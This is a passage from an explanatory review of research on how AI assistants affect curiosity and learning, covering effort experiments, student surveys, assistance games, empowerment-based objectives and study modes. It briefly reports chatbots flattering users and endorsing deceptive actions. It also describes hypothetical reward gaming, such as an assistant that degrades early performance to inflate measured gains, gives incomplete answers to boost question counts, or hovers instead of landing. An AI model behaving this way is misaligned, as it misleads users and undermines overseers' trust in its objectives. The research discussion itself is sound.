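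Nobody has tested this theory yet. Monosov calls it a "toy framework" and proposes an experiment that would vary the kinds of questions people have had answered recently, then record which ones they choose over the following days. Researchers would need to make their prediction in advance, because a theory whose weights can move in either direction can fit almost any result, which was Thornton's complaint about the dark room. They would also have to distinguish a change in the weights from a simple response to a tool that takes less effort. If only the effort has changed, the woman's old habits should return when the assistant is gone.

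The formula also does not obviously account for the desire to find the answer oneself. Metcalfe and colleagues thought this desire was why curious students waited before asking for an answer they could have had at any time. If they are right, many people will resist instant answers to the questions that interest them most.

### Sixty key presses

If easy answers made questions less interesting, people should feel less curious when they expect an answer to be easy to get. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (Liquin, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 419 people. Participants read trivia questions, learned how much work it would take to see each answer, and rated their curiosity from 1 to 7. In two of the experiments, the work was pressing a key 15 or 60 times. In the other, participants had nine seconds to find a hidden word in a small or large grid of letters, and they saw the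 answer only if they found it.

The table shows the average curiosity of the people who had to do the work for every question.

| Work | People | Curiosity when the work was easy | Curiosity when it was hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a key to see the whole answer | 82 | 3.53 | 3.56 |
| Pressing a key to see each letter | 88 | 4.36 | 4.20 |
| Finding a hidden word | 82 | 4.18 | 4.17 |

The 0.16 gap in the middle row seems to come from people who were already sure they knew the answer. Otherwise, effort made almost no difference to how curious people felt, even in the word puzzles, where they solved 95% of the easy ones they tried but only 42% of the hard ones.

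In the last two experiments, some participants could skip the work and go without the answer, and they did so more often when the work was harder. In the key-pressing experiment, they chose to see the answers to 4.9 out of 10 easy questions and 4.1 out of 10 hard ones. In the puzzle experiment, they made 9.1 attempts for easy questions and 8.0 for hard ones.

These results count against the idea that people find a question less interesting when its answer is easy to get. They also support part of the more hopeful prediction, since people looked up more answers when it took less work. But Liquin didn't measure what people wanted to know next, so the experiments don't show that those answers opened new gaps in their knowledge. The experiments varied the effort in Monosov's formula but not the weights, and because each participant got a mix of easy and hard questions in a single session, they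 couldn't have detected a slow change in what people care about.

The work in these experiments was also unrelated to the questions. Pressing a key 60 times teaches people nothing about planets, so they would learn just as much if a machine did it for them. But someone who reads a chapter to find one fact comes across others on the way, and may finish with a better question than the one she started with. If an assistant supplies the fact, she avoids the effort of reading the chapter and also misses what else she might have learned from it.

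Children may react differently to easy answers. Liquin cites a study by Rett and Walker in which children gave up sooner on finding something out when they were going to get the answer anyway. They may have been less curious, or they may just have seen no point in the work.

### Going back to working alone

Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how people feel when they work without AI after using it. In four experiments, about 3,500 participants did two typical work tasks, such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. According to *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025), people who had used ChatGPT reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation and a 20% rise in boredom when they went back to working alone.

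The comparison with people who never had ChatGPT matters because a second piece of office writing might bore anyone. The study is also large, which makes it some of the better evidence that AI help can make the work that follows less motivating. But motivation to write a performance review is quite different from curiosity. If boredom pushes people to look for something new, as Seiler and Dan argue, a bored employee might even explore more, though probably outside the assigned work.

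The researchers think people lose motivation because they no longer feel in charge of the work. In their own summary, the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, they write that they measured people's sense of control as well as their motivation and boredom. A loss of control fits the task people did with ChatGPT better than the next task, when they were fully in charge again. *Perceptions of Control Influence Feelings of Boredom* found that people were bored when they felt they had very little control, but also when they had a great deal, perhaps because there was nothing left to master. This could also explain the boredom if an ordinary email feels like that to someone who has just watched ChatGPT write one in seconds. Or unaided work may feel slow after quick answers, as Liu and colleagues suggested about people skipping fraction problems, in which case the boredom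 might soon wear off.

AI can also make people more motivated. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes a study in which Iranian students who learned English with help from ChatGPT wrote more accurately and were more motivated than a control group. This is compatible with Wu's result, because the Iranian students had help in a course on something they were trying to learn, while Wu's participants had just lost help with a chore.

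### What students report about themselves

Unlike a short experiment, a survey can cover months of use. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about how they used AI in their courses and how they thought about their work. The questions covered reflection (keeping track of one's own understanding), critical thinking, and the need for understanding (wanting to know why something works as well as how to do it).

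Students who used AI more scored lower on reflection (a standardised effect of −0.66), critical thinking (−0.41) and the need for understanding (−0.21). The need for understanding is the closest of the three to curiosity, and the effect on it was the weakest. Choudhuri and colleagues class it as small. Experience with AI didn't seem to protect students. Those who were keenest on technology and most confident with it were more prone to these effects because they used AI more.

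Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that AI use weakens students' habits of thought, which then makes them rely on AI more. But they surveyed each student only once, so they can't tell whether AI use weakened these habits or students with weaker habits used AI more. A student who never cared why a method worked, for example, has an obvious reason to let a chatbot apply it. It is also doubtful that the survey's three measures describe one set of habits. Critical thinking and the need for understanding scored only 0.07 on a scale where 1 would mean the two measures were indistinguishable, so students who were strong in one were hardly more likely to be strong in the other.

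Self-reports are especially problematic here because students have to reflect to report how much they reflect. A student may not notice that she has stopped checking her own understanding, and one who checks it constantly may still rate herself low. *Metacognition of curiosity* cites earlier research in which people often misjudged their own motivation.

In another survey, reported in *Validating the AIM–N*, students who used AI more often were more likely to say that academic tasks felt pointless, with an effect of about 0.30, but they valued learning about as much as other students did. They may have been using AI to get rid of work they saw as busywork, and they were probably right about some of it.

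### Counting questions

Counting the questions people ask would be a better measure of curiosity than asking them how curious they are. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive answers either instantly or the next day for several weeks. Then everyone could spend an afternoon in the same unfamiliar museum, without an AI assistant, while the researchers recorded what they asked the guides.

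The count would need interpretation, because it could support either side. Suppose a man used to ask 10 questions a day, 4 of which led him to further questions. After a month with an assistant, he asks 30 a day, 6 of which do. The share of his questions that lead to others has fallen from 40% to 20%, which could be taken as evidence that instant answers weaken curiosity, even though the number of such questions has risen.

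The total seems more important if the other 24 questions take only a few minutes. The share would matter more if those 24 took up the time he used to spend on the six, or if he no longer pursued the six beyond the first reply. For groups of people, Monosov proposes tracking the number of questions, the range of topics they cover, and the share that could open new knowledge gaps for everyone, so that many trivial questions aren't mistaken for greater curiosity.

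### Flattery and the discomfort of not knowing

A chatbot might end an inquiry early by answering quickly. Mishra and Henriksen (2025) argue in *The Curiosity Paradox* that chatbots also make people too comfortable. They start from the psychologist Jordan Litman's distinction between two kinds of curiosity. Discovery curiosity is the enjoyment of exploring, and people who feel it are happy to leave a question open for a while. Deprivation curiosity is the urge to resolve a particular uncertainty, and it stops when the person gets an answer.

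Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. Mishra and Henriksen cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again.

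A good teacher would contradict a student or ask for another explanation, which prolongs the discomfort enough for the student to think. A flattering chatbot removes that discomfort. Mishra and Henriksen suggest that students who experience this often enough could come to associate learning with the relief of getting an answer, which they call the "deprivation curiosity trap". They add that people high in deprivation curiosity may be poor at spotting bad answers. In a study by Zedelius and colleagues, such people were more likely to believe false claims and to say they had heard of things the researchers had made up.

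The argument is plausible, but nobody has observed the trap. The evidence about flattery comes from advice on people's past behavior, and a chatbot that excuses a lie might still correct a mistake about fractions. Flattery is also a separate problem from speed. A blunt assistant would answer the woman's question about the violin just as quickly, and flattery would do her no extra harm unless she had guessed wrong.

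Flattery could do the most damage when a student guesses wrong. The review *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people were more curious after answering a trivia question incorrectly than after answering correctly. If a student says that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the sun, and a chatbot praises her reasoning before adding some detail about the Earth's tilt, she may never realise that she was wrong, and so miss the surprise that would have made her want to know more.

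The distinction between the two kinds of curiosity also suggests that Loewenstein's two predictions could each be right about different people. Someone who enjoys exploring may use an answer to form the next question, while someone who wants relief from not knowing will stop there. Mishra and Henriksen expect people in the first group to use AI well, but worry that it will give even them a version of the subject with the contradictions taken out.

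### What an assistant takes over

Over hundreds of problems, Harlow's monkeys learned how to learn by working out what to do after a right or wrong choice. If Harlow had lifted the correct object for them every time, they would have got more of the food underneath but had much less reason to work out how to choose.

For people, learning to learn depends heavily on metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking. *Piquing Curiosity* divides it into monitoring, or keeping track of what one knows, and control, or deciding what to do about it. Desvaux and colleagues argue that curiosity relies on both. They imagine a teacher who puts an ice cube on a plate and asks what will happen if it stays there all morning. The pupils guess, one asks what would happen if they added salt, and the teacher has them design small experiments.

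The pupil who asked about salt has to notice that he doesn't know the answer, judge whether he could find it, choose how to look for it, and check what he finds. If he asks an assistant instead, it chooses the method for him and makes it seem unnecessary to judge whether he could find the answer himself. He still has to notice that he doesn't know and check the answer, but both steps become easier to skip.

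A pupil must notice a gap in his knowledge before he can type a question, but he may miss the next gap. Liquin cites research in which easy access to online information made people overestimate their own knowledge, and early signs that AI has the same effect. If the pupil reads that salt lowers the freezing point of water, he may feel he understands and not notice that he can't explain why.

People avoid wasting time on random things such as static and coin tosses by judging whether something can be learned. Desvaux and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose program has two parts. One learns to predict the results of the robot's movements. The other tracks learning progress and steers the robot towards the activities where progress is greatest. A pupil with an AI assistant can skip this judgement, because asking about ice takes no more effort than asking about the origin of the universe.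 But he also doesn't find out which questions he could have answered himself.

Choosing a method is the part he gives up most completely. Without the assistant, he might put salt on his only ice cube, watch it melt, and realise that he can't tell whether the salt made it melt faster. Next time he would use two cubes and salt only one. The same lesson would help him years later if he wanted to know whether a medicine worked. The assistant gives him the results of other people's careful experiments, so he has no occasion to make the mistake and learn from it.

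Checking is harder with an assistant in some ways. With two cubes he can see whether his guess was right, but with a written answer he has to ask for reasons, look for another source, or get some ice and test it. Students can also finish work with an assistant without finding out how much of it they understand. Choudhuri and colleagues mention studies by Prather and colleagues in which programming students with AI worked faster and felt more confident, yet had trouble explaining their own solutions and adapting when the AI's suggestions failed.

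None of this has to happen. The pupil could ask the assistant how to test his idea and then test it, and some developers have built AI systems that ask questions instead of answering them. Desvaux and colleagues are warning about the default way of using chatbots. They also report that classroom programmes for encouraging curiosity have had mixed results, so schools may find it hard to restore these habits once pupils have lost them.

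### One skill, or every later skill

Losing the ability to learn would be worse than losing any one skill, because it would affect everything the person tried to learn afterwards. In the example of the 30 tasks, a woman who has mastered the work, forgets it and has to relearn it from the start loses 2.25 successes, but only once.

Suppose instead that she forgets nothing, but she learns new skills half as fast, improving by 2.5 percentage points per task instead of 5. She then reaches 95% on the nineteenth task with each new skill instead of the tenth, and can expect about 24.2 successes in 30 tasks instead of 26.25. She loses about 2 successes on each new skill, so by the second skill she has lost more than she did by forgetting.

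But the argument rests on the assumption that learning to learn is a single ability that people carry from one subject to another. Harlow's monkeys became very good at one type of problem, but that doesn't show they would have learned to open a latch any faster. If people learn how to learn separately in each field, a student who lets a chatbot plan all his chemistry experiments may be no worse at learning Italian.

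People could also learn new ways of learning. Someone who uses an assistant every day may get better at asking precise questions and recognising suspicious answers, which would help her in many subjects. Even if she becomes slower at learning without the assistant, she might learn so much faster with it that she learns more overall, as long as it keeps working.

Very little research addresses these questions. The experiments with fractions, maths practice and the Trio library tested people on what they had just been practising, so their lower scores don't show how quickly they would have learned something else. In a better test, students would study one subject for a term, with or without an assistant, and then all learn an unrelated subject alone. Researchers would compare how fast the two groups improved in the second subject, much as Harlow compared his monkeys' performance on early and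 late problems. They would also need to give the students some choice about how to study, because students who only follow a teacher's plan can't show whether they can still make their own.

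## Objectives for an assistant that counts the person's learning

People rate a chatbot's reply soon after they get it, so their ratings can't reflect what they will be able to do without the chatbot a month later. Training a chatbot to earn high ratings therefore doesn't protect their skills. To help people without weakening them, an assistant would need a different objective (the quantity it is trained to maximize). Researchers have proposed that an assistant should find out what the person wants, increase what the person can bring about, or improve how well the person later works alone.

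### Finding out what the person wants

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat helping as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now often call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward. It depends on the state of the world, on what each of them does, and on θ, which stands for what the person wants:

reward = *R*(state, person's action, robot's action; θ).

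The person knows θ. The robot starts with a range of possible values for θ and narrows it by watching the person act. The robot's reward is the person's reward, so if it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it makes them coffee rather than trying to get coffee for itself.

In one example, a woman needs office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she barely prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that sees this may infer that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot can infer that she wants both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. The game therefore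 rewards this kind of teaching, even though its rules don't explicitly include it.

The learner in this game is therefore the robot, not the person. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) call the person "a full information agent" in a later paper on the same game, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They no longer assume that the person acts rationally, but the person still knows θ from the start.

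Stuart Russell, who imagined a machine that refuses to tie shoelaces, is one of the four authors of the 2016 paper. Whether a robot playing this game would ever refuse depends on how its designers describe the person. Suppose dinner is worth 10 points to a man if the robot cooks and 6 if he cooks. Cooking also improves his skill, and the improvement is worth *v* points to him:

robot cooks: 10

he cooks: 6 + *v*

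If the designers treat his skill as fixed, *v* doesn't appear in the calculation and the robot always cooks. If they let his skill change but he has no use for it and doesn't care about having it, *v* is zero and the robot always cooks. The robot should leave the cooking to him only if his skill can change and the improvement is worth more than 4 points to him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play perfectly while tracking only the state of the world and its own beliefs about θ. So the robot will ignore the man's skill unless the designers make it part of the state.

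The robot may also not know *v*. If it thinks 0 and 6 are equally likely, it expects 6 + 3 = 9 points if he cooks and 10 if it cooks, so it cooks. If it knew *v*, it would get 10 points in one case and 12 in the other, or 11 on average, so asking a short question is worthwhile. The man could also tell the robot by insisting on cooking when he is tired. But if he accepts dinner every night because it is easy, the robot will grow more confident that he doesn't care about cooking, and it may be wrong. People who admit that they turn to chatbots too quickly would mislead an assistant in the same way.

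Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that θ never changes. After a year of good dinners the man might lose interest in cooking, and their game can't represent that. So it doesn't protect against an assistant that gradually changes what people want, which was the main worry of Mitelut and colleagues.

### Counting rooms

An assistant could avoid guessing what people want by giving them more control over what happens. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, noticed that many things animals and people seek have this in common. Money gives a person more options, and sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around. In the board game Othello, players got better once they understood the value of having many moves available. They proposed measuring this kind of control in bits:

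empowerment = the maximum of *I*(*A*; *S*) over all ways of choosing *A*.

*A* is a sequence of actions, and *S* is what the agent senses afterwards. *I* is the mutual information between them, which measures how much someone could learn about the actions, on average, from seeing only the result. Information theorists call the maximum of *I* the capacity of a channel, such as the most information a telephone line can carry. For empowerment, the channel runs from a person's actions to what they sense afterwards.

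If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. A woman in a corridor with four unlocked rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If an assistant unlocks four more, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it locks her in the room it predicts she will like best, she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even if the prediction is correct.

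Only results that the person can choose and tell apart count toward empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, point out that a robot adds nothing by opening a door too small for the person, or a second door to the same place. Variety the person can't control adds nothing either. If each of the eight doors led to a random room every time, the woman would see plenty of rooms but have 0 bits of empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) connects this lack of control to learned helplessness, the psychologist Martin Seligman's idea that people avoid situations in which their actions seem to make no difference. It also cites a study in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration.

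### Clearing the way

Du and colleagues used empowerment to train assistants. They added it to whatever else the assistant was supposed to do, such as avoiding collisions:

reward = original reward + *c* × the person's empowerment.

The weight *c* sets how much empowerment matters. In the paper's example, a person is trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could move the objects and let the person walk. The paper's method favours moving the objects.

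The first test was a simulation in which blocks surrounded a person on a grid and a robot could move the blocks. When one robot tried to infer the person's destination from two possible places, and one of them was right, the person always got there, in about 2.6 steps. When the real destination wasn't on the robot's list, the person got there only 55% of the time. Sometimes the robot put a block on the destination, and the person stopped beside it and waited, which gave the robot no further clues. With the robot that maximised empowerment, the person always arrived, but took 4.8 steps.

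Du and colleagues then had 20 people play a video game in which they tried to land a spacecraft while sharing the controls with a program. People landed successfully 17% of the time when the program's training had rewarded only landing, and 33% when it had also rewarded empowerment. They estimated empowerment roughly, from how far apart the craft ended up in ten random continuations. In practice the program steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer.

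The players might have been learning to fly better or to rely on the program. The researchers treated improvement over time as something that could distort the comparison, so they gave everyone 25 practice games and varied which program came first. This made sense for comparing the programs, but the landing rates don't measure how well anyone would have flown alone afterwards.

### Forgotten codes

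A person can lose a skill without their empowerment score falling, as with Mitelut and colleagues' measure of agency. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that the maximum in the definition of empowerment covers every possible way of acting and isn't a prediction of what the person will do. It also treats the robot's behaviour as part of the person's surroundings, so anything the robot will do for the person counts towards what the person can achieve.

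Suppose each of the eight rooms has a keypad with its own code, and a man knows all eight codes. He gets an assistant that opens any door he names. After a few years he remembers only two of the codes.

| | With the assistant | Alone, counting every code he could type | Alone, counting only codes he knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he had the assistant's help for years | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
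| Afterwards | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |

The middle column doesn't change because the keypads accept the same codes whether or not he remembers them. Only the last column shows that he has lost anything. An assistant that maximised the first column would have no reason to make him practise.

Myers and colleagues (2024) propose a more realistic measure, effective empowerment, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. It depends on how the person actually behaves, so it doesn't count codes the person would never type. But the researchers measure it while the person is working with the robot. If the man can get into any room by naming it, his requests control where he goes as well as the codes did, and he still has 3 bits.

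Measuring actual behaviour also makes predictable people seem to have less power than they do. The man who plays the same singer on nine evenings out of ten could play anything he likes. But if we count only whether he plays that singer or something else, his effective empowerment is at most 0.47 bits per evening, while it could be as high as 1 bit if he did each half the time. An assistant could raise this measure by getting him to choose more randomly, which he may not want.

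Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough period, more effective empowerment guarantees a higher average reward, provided that people's goals are spread evenly over every possible state of the world and every state is reachable. Real people's goals are far from evenly spread. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who decide to have a child. They will have far fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them from having the child.

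The method did well with simulated people. In Overcooked, a cooking game where a helper passed ingredients around a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with a helper that used the method, 69 with one that moved at random, and 39 with one that tried to work out the person's reward. Myers and colleagues say they still need to test the method with real people.

### A language model that stops at decisions

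*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that helps people write code. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code with one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to finish the predictable part and stop before the programmer has a real decision to make.

The researchers took programs that people had written and cut each off at a random point. A language model then estimated how likely each next piece was, and the assistant learned to supply the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The first three have a combined probability of about 0.85, and all four about 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces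 and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The 18 participants in a study preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The method doesn't require ratings, because it learns from code that people have already written.

This seems a good way to leave decisions to people, but it doesn't protect their skills. An assistant that writes all the routine code takes away the practice that a beginner may need most. The threshold also depends on what a language model can predict, and a line that the model predicts easily may be new to the person. People using Arnold and colleagues' keyboard wrote shorter captions even when it made suggestions only if its confidence was high, which is another reason for caution. Ellis and colleagues' figures measure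 how useful the assistant was while people had it, and those figures could be just as good if the programmers were forgetting how to write a loop.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) instead uses effective empowerment to score language models that act on their own. An assistant could score well on that measure while the person it worked for was losing control.

### Adding later success to the score

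If designers want an assistant to protect people's skills, the most direct way is to reward it for them:

score = present success + *w* × future unaided success.

The weight *w* is the value of later success without help relative to success now. If *w* is zero, only the current task matters.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested an objective of this kind. They wrote it as

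reward = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*,

where *p* is whether the person answers the current question correctly and *d* is whether they later answer a question on the same topic correctly without AI. Dividing by 1 − λ gives the formula above with *w* = λ/(1 − λ). When λ is 0.5, *w* is 1, so present and later success count equally.

Participants chose exercises for fictional people. For example, they had to decide which of two sets of exercises would better suit Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. For each question, the program could give no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or a button that revealed the recommendation. With an explanation alone, participants might be told that pilates improves flexibility and have to work out for themselves which set was better.

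The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help and recorded how well they did at the time and on later questions without help. The program learned from these records which kind of help to give in each of 64 situations. These differed in the topic, how much the person knew, whether the AI's recommendation was right, and the person's need for cognition (how much they enjoy mental effort).

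In the first experiment, 316 people used one of three versions. One aimed at immediate accuracy (λ = 0), one aimed at learning (λ = 1), and one always gave a recommendation with an explanation. Among people with a low need for cognition, those who used the learning version did better on the final unaided questions than those who used the accuracy version. There was no reliable difference between these two versions among people with a high need for cognition. Neither group did reliably better with the learning version than with the version that always gave a recommendation.

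The second experiment had 964 participants and six versions, including one that weighed both goals equally (λ = 0.5). The versions made no reliable difference to learning in either group. The equal-weight version was about as accurate as the one that aimed only at accuracy, so counting learning seems to have barely reduced accuracy, but it had no clear benefit.

Aiming at accuracy worked much better. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition who used the accuracy version got 77% of questions right, compared with 73% for the AI's own recommendations. But the program did this largely by withholding help when the AI was wrong. To do so, it used information the researchers supplied about when the AI was wrong, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

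The experiments also show why it isn't enough to let people ask for help when they want it. When the recommendation was behind a button, people with a high need for cognition clicked it 52% of the time and the others 21%, so the same design gave the two groups very different help. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they were also more likely to go along with the AI when it was wrong.

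### A doctor and three tests

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) works out mathematically when an assistant should accept worse results now so that a person can learn. In its example, an algorithm chooses which medical test results a doctor sees. The doctor uses them to predict a patient's risk, but she gives some of the tests the wrong weight.

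| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if she sees it | Error if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

The error from a test she sees is the square of the difference between her weight and the true weight, and the error from a test she doesn't see is the square of the true weight. Test 1 is the most informative, but she overrates it so much that she does better without it. For a single patient, the algorithm should show her tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0925. Showing her all three would give 0.2525.

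Now suppose she learns the true weight of a test after using it once. If she sees all three tests, she makes an error of 0.2525 with the first patient and none after that. If she sees only tests 2 and 3, she makes an error of 0.0925 with the first patient and 0.09 with every later one, because she never learns about test 1. After three patients these errors total 0.2725, which is more than 0.2525, so by then it would have been better to show her all three tests.

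The algorithm may give later patients less weight. If each patient counts δ times as much as the one before, with δ between 0 and 1, teaching her is better when

0.2525 < 0.0925 + 0.09 × δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is above 0.64. Noti and colleagues call δ the algorithm's patience. They proved that a more patient algorithm chooses more informative tests, and that it does the same for people who learn more efficiently. They also found that the algorithm never has to build up gradually from easy tests to hard ones, because showing the same set every time is always among the best plans.

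That last result depends on the tests being unrelated. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) considers related tests, such as chest X-rays and oxygen levels in patients with pneumonia. A doctor who never sees the oxygen readings will still take oxygen into account but misjudge its importance. In that case, an algorithm that doesn't vary its recommendations enough can do arbitrarily worse than one that varies them at first.

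In both of these models the doctor makes the prediction, so she has to learn. But the algorithm still chooses the tests, and its score doesn't include how well she would choose them herself. She could become excellent at reading results yet not know which tests to order if the algorithm were unavailable. To protect her ability to choose tests, the score would have to include some patients she handled entirely alone.

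An assistant may withhold help for reasons other than teaching. *When not to help* (2025) models an AI that decides at each step whether to give advice. In this model, a person's chance of being right without advice depends only on the task, so the person can't learn and the AI can't be withholding advice to teach them.

### Waiting for the evidence

Learning takes much longer to measure than success on the current task. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, the session took a typical participant about 14 minutes, so the final questions tested what people still remembered after a few minutes. An assistant meant to protect skills for years would need to be tested much later, and developers might replace the assistant before the results came in.

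The results are also noisy. Each question in these experiments had two possible answers, so someone who guessed at all six final questions in the first had about a 34% chance of getting at least four right. A program that rewards whatever came before a good score will therefore often reward help that taught people nothing. Asking people what they learned isn't reliable either. In the second experiment, people with a high need for cognition thought they had learned more from the accuracy version than from the learning version, although their scores didn't reliably differ.

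An assistant can estimate empowerment immediately from a model of the surroundings, but only because the usual measure leaves out what the person has learned or forgotten. In the assistance game, the robot has to know how much the man will improve by cooking before it can decide whether to leave the cooking to him, and somebody has to measure that. Noti and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that the algorithm knows what the doctor believes and how fast she learns.

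An assistant with many users could collect this evidence by occasionally asking a few of them to do a task alone. It would learn more if it chose them at random, but some of those chosen would need help that day.

### Withheld help and easy gains

An assistant that gets credit for unaided success may help too little. In the 30-task example, doing the first task alone lowers a beginner's chance of success by 45 percentage points, but adds 5 points to her chance on each of *n* later tasks without help. The assistant should then withhold help if

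*w* × *n* × 0.05 > 0.45,

or when *w* × *n* is more than 9. If *w* is 1, it should let her struggle if she will do ten more such tasks alone, and help her if she will do only one. An assistant that overestimates *n* will give lessons to someone who just wants to fill in a form they will never see again. Noti and colleagues add that in an emergency it may be best to work with what the person can already do, even if they could learn more.

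The assistant may also favour the skills that are easiest to improve. If an hour with flashcards raises a history student's marks on dates by 20 points, while an hour of arguing about causes raises her essay marks by 5, an assistant that counts points will choose flashcards. Rewarding the assistant for improvement rather than for the final score creates another problem, because it could increase its reward by making her do badly at the start. If confusing explanations reduced her first score from 60 to 40, and she then reached 80, she would seem to have gained 40 points instead of 20. Buçinca and colleagues rewarded later correct answers, which avoids this problem.

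None of these formulas measures curiosity. A student could get excellent marks on every unaided test without ever asking a question of her own. Empowerment comes closest because it measures how much a person could explore, but it is just as high if she never explores. Designers could reward an assistant for the number of questions people go on to ask, but the assistant could raise that number by giving incomplete answers.

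Maximising empowerment can also fail by keeping people from committing themselves. The goal of the game was to land, but when Du and colleagues made *c* too large, their program ignored the player and hovered, because a hovering craft can still go anywhere and a landed one can't. An assistant in an assistance game has less reason to block commitment, since it gains only when the person does. But this protection depends on how accurately it models what the person wants.

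### Who sets the weight

Someone has to choose *w*, λ, δ or *c*, and no experiment can show which value is right. Du and colleagues tried values of *c* from 0.00001 to 10 in simulations and used 0.001 because it led to the most successful landings, which works for a game with a clear goal. In Noti and colleagues' model, whoever deploys the algorithm chooses its patience, δ. A hospital that trains doctors might choose a δ above 0.64, while an agency that hires them by the week might choose a lower one.

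Teaching the user may leave other people worse off. When the algorithm teaches the doctor, the first patient gets a prediction with an error of 0.2525 instead of 0.0925, and later patients benefit. Hospitals already accept this tradeoff when they let trainees practise, but they usually have a senior doctor in the room. Assistants that increase empowerment raise a similar question about whose empowerment to increase. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can help its user in a way that leaves a bystander with fewer possible futures.

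The assistance game offers the most attractive way to set the weight on ability, since the weight is part of θ and so belongs to the person. The robot doesn't have to infer it from behaviour alone. For example, a woman could tell her assistant that she wants to learn to program but never wants to understand her taxes, and it could set *w* high for programming and at zero for taxes. The weight could also reflect how likely she is to lose the assistant's help, which matters even for skills she doesn't care about.

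She might still ask for finished code on Friday afternoon, an hour before a deadline. If θ never changes in the game, the robot would treat her request as more evidence about a single fixed preference and revise its estimate of how much she wants to learn. But she may want to learn just as much as before and also want the code now. The robot's designers would have to decide in advance whether it can put what she said on Monday ahead of what she asks for on Friday.

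## Hints, study modes and who controls the help

The makers of the best-known assistants have mostly left that decision to the user. OpenAI introduced a Study Mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google followed eight days later with Guided Learning in Gemini. Both lead people through a problem with questions and hints instead of just giving the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) lists the ability to turn the mode on and off during a conversation as a feature. Students can also easily switch from Guided Learning back to direct answers, according to Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race*. So on Friday afternoon, the woman who wants to learn programming can leave the study mode and ask for the finished code.

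Whether this arrangement is good depends on how much people learn from hints and what they do when they can get the answer instead.

### One question, two study modes

The simplest tutor that gives hints helps with a set problem without revealing the solution. Suppose an exercise shows a particle's wave function as a curve and asks where the particle is most likely to be. The tutor might suggest squaring the curve's height, leaving the student to do that and find where the result is largest.

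Study Mode and Guided Learning must also handle broad requests that have no single solution to withhold. For Tech & Learning's *Gemini’s Guided Learning Mode From Google AI*, the journalist Erik Ofgang asked both to help teach him about wave mechanics and the Schrödinger equation, which describes how a wave function changes over time.

Gemini explained in a short paragraph that particles such as electrons can also act like waves. It then asked whether he had heard of the de Broglie hypothesis, and what he knew about it or thought it might mean. ChatGPT first asked how much maths and physics he had studied. It then explained that the wave function describes how likely a particle is to be in different places, and ended by asking whether Ψ is itself the probability or whether "we have to do something to Ψ" first.

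Neither question leaves the learner much to work out. Gemini had just explained that particles act like waves, which is de Broglie's hypothesis, and the wording of ChatGPT's question strongly hints that something has to be done to Ψ. Still, both replies give the learner a reason to stop and think before reading on. Ofgang preferred Gemini's reply and found ChatGPT's colder and more like a test. That is one person's impression of one exchange, and a learner might gain more from the reply that felt like a test. He liked Guided Learning in general, though he once couldn't get a good definition of sine and cosine from it.

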